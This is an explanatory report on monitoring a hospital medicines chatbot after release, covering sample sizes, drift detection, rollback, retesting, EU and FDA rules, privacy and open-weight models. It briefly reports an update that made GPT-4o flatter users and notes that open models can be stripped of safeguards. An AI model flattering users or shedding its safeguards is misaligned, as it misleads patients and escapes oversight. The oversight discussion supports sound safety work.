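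To find out why, a pharmacist reads 50 of the referred conversations and notices that many patients use brand names that are missing from the leaflet store. The company adds the names, reruns the tests that the change could affect and checks the referral rate again a month later.

Noticing a problem achieves little if the people in charge do not learn how serious it is, as at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The hospital should therefore name the person who can restrict or switch off the assistant, including at night, and write rules for that person in advance:

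- **Correct:** After any dangerous answer, a pharmacist phones the patient the same day and the company looks for the cause.
- **Restrict:** If nobody finds the cause within two days, all questions on that subject go to the phone line.
- **Withdraw:** The assistant goes offline if dangerous answers appear on several subjects with no common cause, or if the overall rate is clearly above the limit.

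Each failure then becomes a permanent test, in several wordings, that every later version has to pass. Staff should keep these test questions separate from the ones they use to estimate the failure rate. The test questions were chosen because the assistant got them wrong, so they are not a fair sample of what patients ask.

### What 500 conversations can show

Suppose pharmacists review 500 conversations a month, picked at random, with one question in each. At two minutes a conversation, this takes about 17 hours. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

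1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Dangerous answers among 1,700 questions | Chance of at least one in the sample | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.3% | 5.1 | 78% | 44% |
| 1% | 17 | 99% | 96% |

The hospital's limit is 0.1%. At three times that rate, pharmacists would still find nothing in about one month out of five, so a clean month says little. One dangerous answer doesn't prove that the assistant has exceeded the limit either, since an assistant exactly at the limit would produce one in the sample in 39% of months. Staff should investigate every dangerous answer but use several months of results to judge the rate. It would take six clean months to match the evidence from about 3,000 safe answers that the hospital required before release. (These figures assume that pharmacists recognise every dangerous answer they read.)

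A random sample is particularly weak for rare subjects. Only about 25 of the 500 sampled conversations would concern blood thinners. If the assistant began to give dangerous answers to 1% of those questions, the sample would have a 22% chance of including one. With a targeted search, pharmacists could read all of the roughly 85 conversations about blood thinners each month in under three hours, which would raise the chance to 57%.

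Neither method shows what happened after the conversation. Complaints sometimes do, but a patient who received a confident wrong answer may never realise it was wrong. Participants in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or to answer them only when unhappy. The hospital also needs incident reports from its own wards. When a patient returns with a bleed, staff can check whether they had asked the assistant about a blood thinner.

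Only the random sample can be used to estimate the overall rate, because people complain selectively and staff direct targeted searches at risky areas. Incident counts should also be reported with a measure of use. If complaints rise from two to four while the number of questions triples, the complaint rate has fallen.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 cases of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during tests in California between 2017 and 2019. Four companies ranked in a different order by total events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling slightly, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from chance once the analysis allowed for more variation between months than a simple random process would produce.

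### Detecting drift

Reading conversations is slow, so organisations also look for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or performance. A common measure of change in inputs is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit-scoring models. Staff sort inputs into categories and compare each category's current share, *a*ᵢ, with its share in a baseline period, *b*ᵢ:

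PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ).

The index is zero when the shares are identical. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change, and one above 0.25 means a large change.

Suppose that in the baseline period, 50% of questions concerned timing and food, 20% missed doses, 10% storage and 20% other subjects. This month missed doses rise to 35%, timing and food fall to 35%, and the rest stay the same. The PSI is

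(−0.15) × ln(0.35/0.50) + 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) ≈ 0.14.

That is enough to investigate. Staff might find that a new discharge letter no longer explains what to do about a missed dose.

Small samples can cause false alarms. When nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of about (*k* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of categories, *n* is the number of current questions and *m* is the number in the baseline. If staff sort 100 questions a week into ten categories and compare them with a baseline of 5,000, the average is about 0.09, and the PSI would exceed 0.1 in roughly a third of ordinary weeks. If they sort all 1,700 of a month's questions instead, the average falls below 0.01.

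Watching many signals causes false alarms too. If staff check 20 independent signals a month and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Other alarms come from real but harmless changes, such as more questions about antihistamines during hay fever season. Raising the thresholds reduces these alarms but delays the discovery of real faults, so Pan and colleagues advise choosing a method based on the consequences of each kind of error.

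The conventional thresholds also don't reflect how dangerous a change is. If questions about blood thinners, the riskiest subject, doubled from 5% to 10% of the total, a PSI comparing them with all other questions would be only 0.04. The hospital should track their share separately.

The PSI of patients' questions cannot detect a change in the answers. If the laboratory alters its model while patients keep asking the same things, the index stays near zero. To detect changes in the answers, the hospital can ask the live assistant the same 200 questions every night and have a program flag any answer that has changed in substance. Vadlamani and colleagues suggest treating all such monitoring as a statistical problem of estimating the risk that a system has broken a stated limit.

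### Staged release and rollback

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by giving it to a few users first. Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients receive a new version for a month, while the rest keep the old one. If the new version gives dangerous answers 1% of the time, those patients receive about two dangerous answers, compared with 17 in a full release. Pharmacists who read all 170 of these patients' conversations have an 82% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is 0.2%, which is still twice the limit, their chance is only 29%. A staged release therefore catches large faults quickly, but small ones still require a long test.

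Running both versions at once also gives a fair comparison, because holidays and new leaflets affect both groups. The hospital should assign patients at random, because patients who volunteer to go first will probably be younger and more confident with technology than those who follow.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o flatter users. The hospital's company should keep the old model, instructions, filters and leaflet store, and practise switching back before it has to. The laboratory may stop offering the old model, so the contract should guarantee several months' notice.

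Rollback does not help patients who have already read a wrong answer. To warn them, the hospital must be able to find out who received it.

### Changes that should trigger a retest

Retesting everything after each small edit would take so much work that staff would start to avoid edits, including useful ones. Instead, the hospital and the company could agree before launch on which tests each kind of change requires.

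| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| The laboratory replaces or alters the model | The full automated run, earlier failures and a new round of red-teaming |
| The company edits the instructions or filters | Earlier failures, missed-dose questions and the referral rate |
| A manufacturer revises a leaflet | Questions about that medicine |
| The hospital redesigns its discharge letter | Whether the assistant finds every medicine and dose in the new layout |
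| A new group of patients gets access | A trial with people from that group, after a review of the intended purpose |
| The assistant gains a tool, such as ordering prescriptions | A new impact assessment, then tests against a dummy system |
| Nothing known has changed for a year | The full automated run with new questions |

The last row is needed because the hospital will not hear about every change. An AI laboratory can alter a hosted model without renaming it, and patients' habits shift gradually.

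### EU monitoring duties and US change plans

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Since the July 2026 amendment, the European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

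Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the reporting deadlines. A provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but within ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must also tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A company that rolls back the hospital's assistant should therefore keep an untouched copy of the faulty version.

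The AI Act requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights law. If the assistant were a medical device and its advice led to a bleed, the company would report the bleed under the EU's separate device rules.

It is unclear whom the two articles bind today. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 to products covered by Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. The amendment did not postpone either article, but it postponed the rules that define a high-risk system to December 2027 or August 2028, as the text on EUR-Lex shows. A provider could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then. The law also set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on reporting, but the Commission was still consulting on a draft that November, according to the European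 Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

A company that improves an AI medical device may need new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each significant change, which discourages repairs. Since December 2022, US law has let a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the changes the company intends to make, sets out the methods and pass marks it will use to test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

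| | EU Articles 72 and 73 | FDA change plans |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find and report problems after release | To allow specified changes without a new application |
| Required? | Yes, for high-risk systems | No, the company chooses |
| Regulator's role | Receives incident reports and can investigate | Reviews the planned changes and tests before sale |
| Reporting harm | Within 15, ten or two days | Not part of the plan; separate rules normally give manufacturers 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries |

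For the hospital's assistant, a change plan might cover new leaflets and brand names. A plan to "replace the language model with a better one" would probably be too vague, because nobody could specify in advance how the new model would differ. The EU has a partial equivalent, under which a high-risk system that keeps learning after release does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider defined and documented at the original assessment.

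A good arrangement would combine change plans with monitoring. A change plan lets a company repair a known fault quickly, but its tests cover only what the company and the regulator anticipated. Monitoring can find problems they missed, but this helps little if the company must then wait months for permission to fix them.

Under a separate EU duty, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, writes that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face, but warns that the Act may not require reports of similar incidents in future. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

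### The privacy objection

Monitoring means that a person or program reads what people type. Patients might mention a pregnancy, an addiction or a medicine they have hidden from their family, and collected conversations are a target for thieves. Patients who know that staff may read their messages might also leave out facts the assistant needs, which would make its answers worse.

Removing names only partly protects privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details of activity can identify a person, and that software for detecting personal information misses much sensitive information. A conversation about a rare drug on a particular date might identify one of the hospital's patients. Deleting the drug and the date would protect the patient, but then a pharmacist could not tell whether the answer was right.

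Another method is to report only on groups of conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio has a model summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. Analysts can then see, without reading any one person's messages, that many people ask about missed doses. Clio's developers acknowledge that protecting privacy means losing some detail, and that the tool cannot establish for certain what a user intended. The method can show trends in use, but not whether the assistant gave a particular patient the dose in her discharge letter.

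Strict privacy can also delay repairs. During the 2025 decline in answer quality, Anthropic's engineers had limited access to users' conversations unless users had submitted them as feedback, which made the faults harder to find. If the hospital kept no record of which patient had each conversation, it could not phone the people who had received a dangerous answer.

The hospital can reduce the intrusion without giving up review. Programs could scan all conversations for warning signs, while only pharmacists already bound by patient confidentiality read the flagged ones and the random sample. The company would receive failures with identifying details removed. Only the hospital would hold the key that links conversations to patients, and it would delete the key and the conversations after a fixed period. The hospital should tell patients all this before their first question, and those who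 object should still be able to use the phone line. This much review seems justified for a medicines assistant because nobody checks its answers before patients act on them. The case is weaker for a general chatbot whose developer's employees owe users no duty of confidentiality, so that developer should rely more on group-level analysis and reports that users choose to send.

### Models that nobody can recall

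All of this assumes that someone can see how people use the system and switch it off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives up both abilities. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, remove its safeguards or train it for another purpose. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Participants also warned that people can retrain these models to produce child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations are not checking for this.

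The developer can still publish a corrected version, warn users and ask hosting sites to remove a dangerous copy. These steps help people who want a safe model, but they don't stop someone who wants the dangerous one. Developers therefore need stricter testing before they publish weights than before they offer a model through their own servers. They can also offer a model through their servers for some months before publishing its weights, so that they can monitor it while they can still withdraw it.

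For a deployer, though, open weights can make monitoring easier. If the hospital ran the assistant on its own copy, no laboratory could change or retire the model without the hospital knowing, the hospital could always return to the old version, and patients' conversations would never have to leave the building. But the hospital would also have to do work that a laboratory otherwise does, such as watching for newly discovered attacks and installing corrections. And if the developer found a serious fault, it might have no way of knowing that the hospital was using the model.
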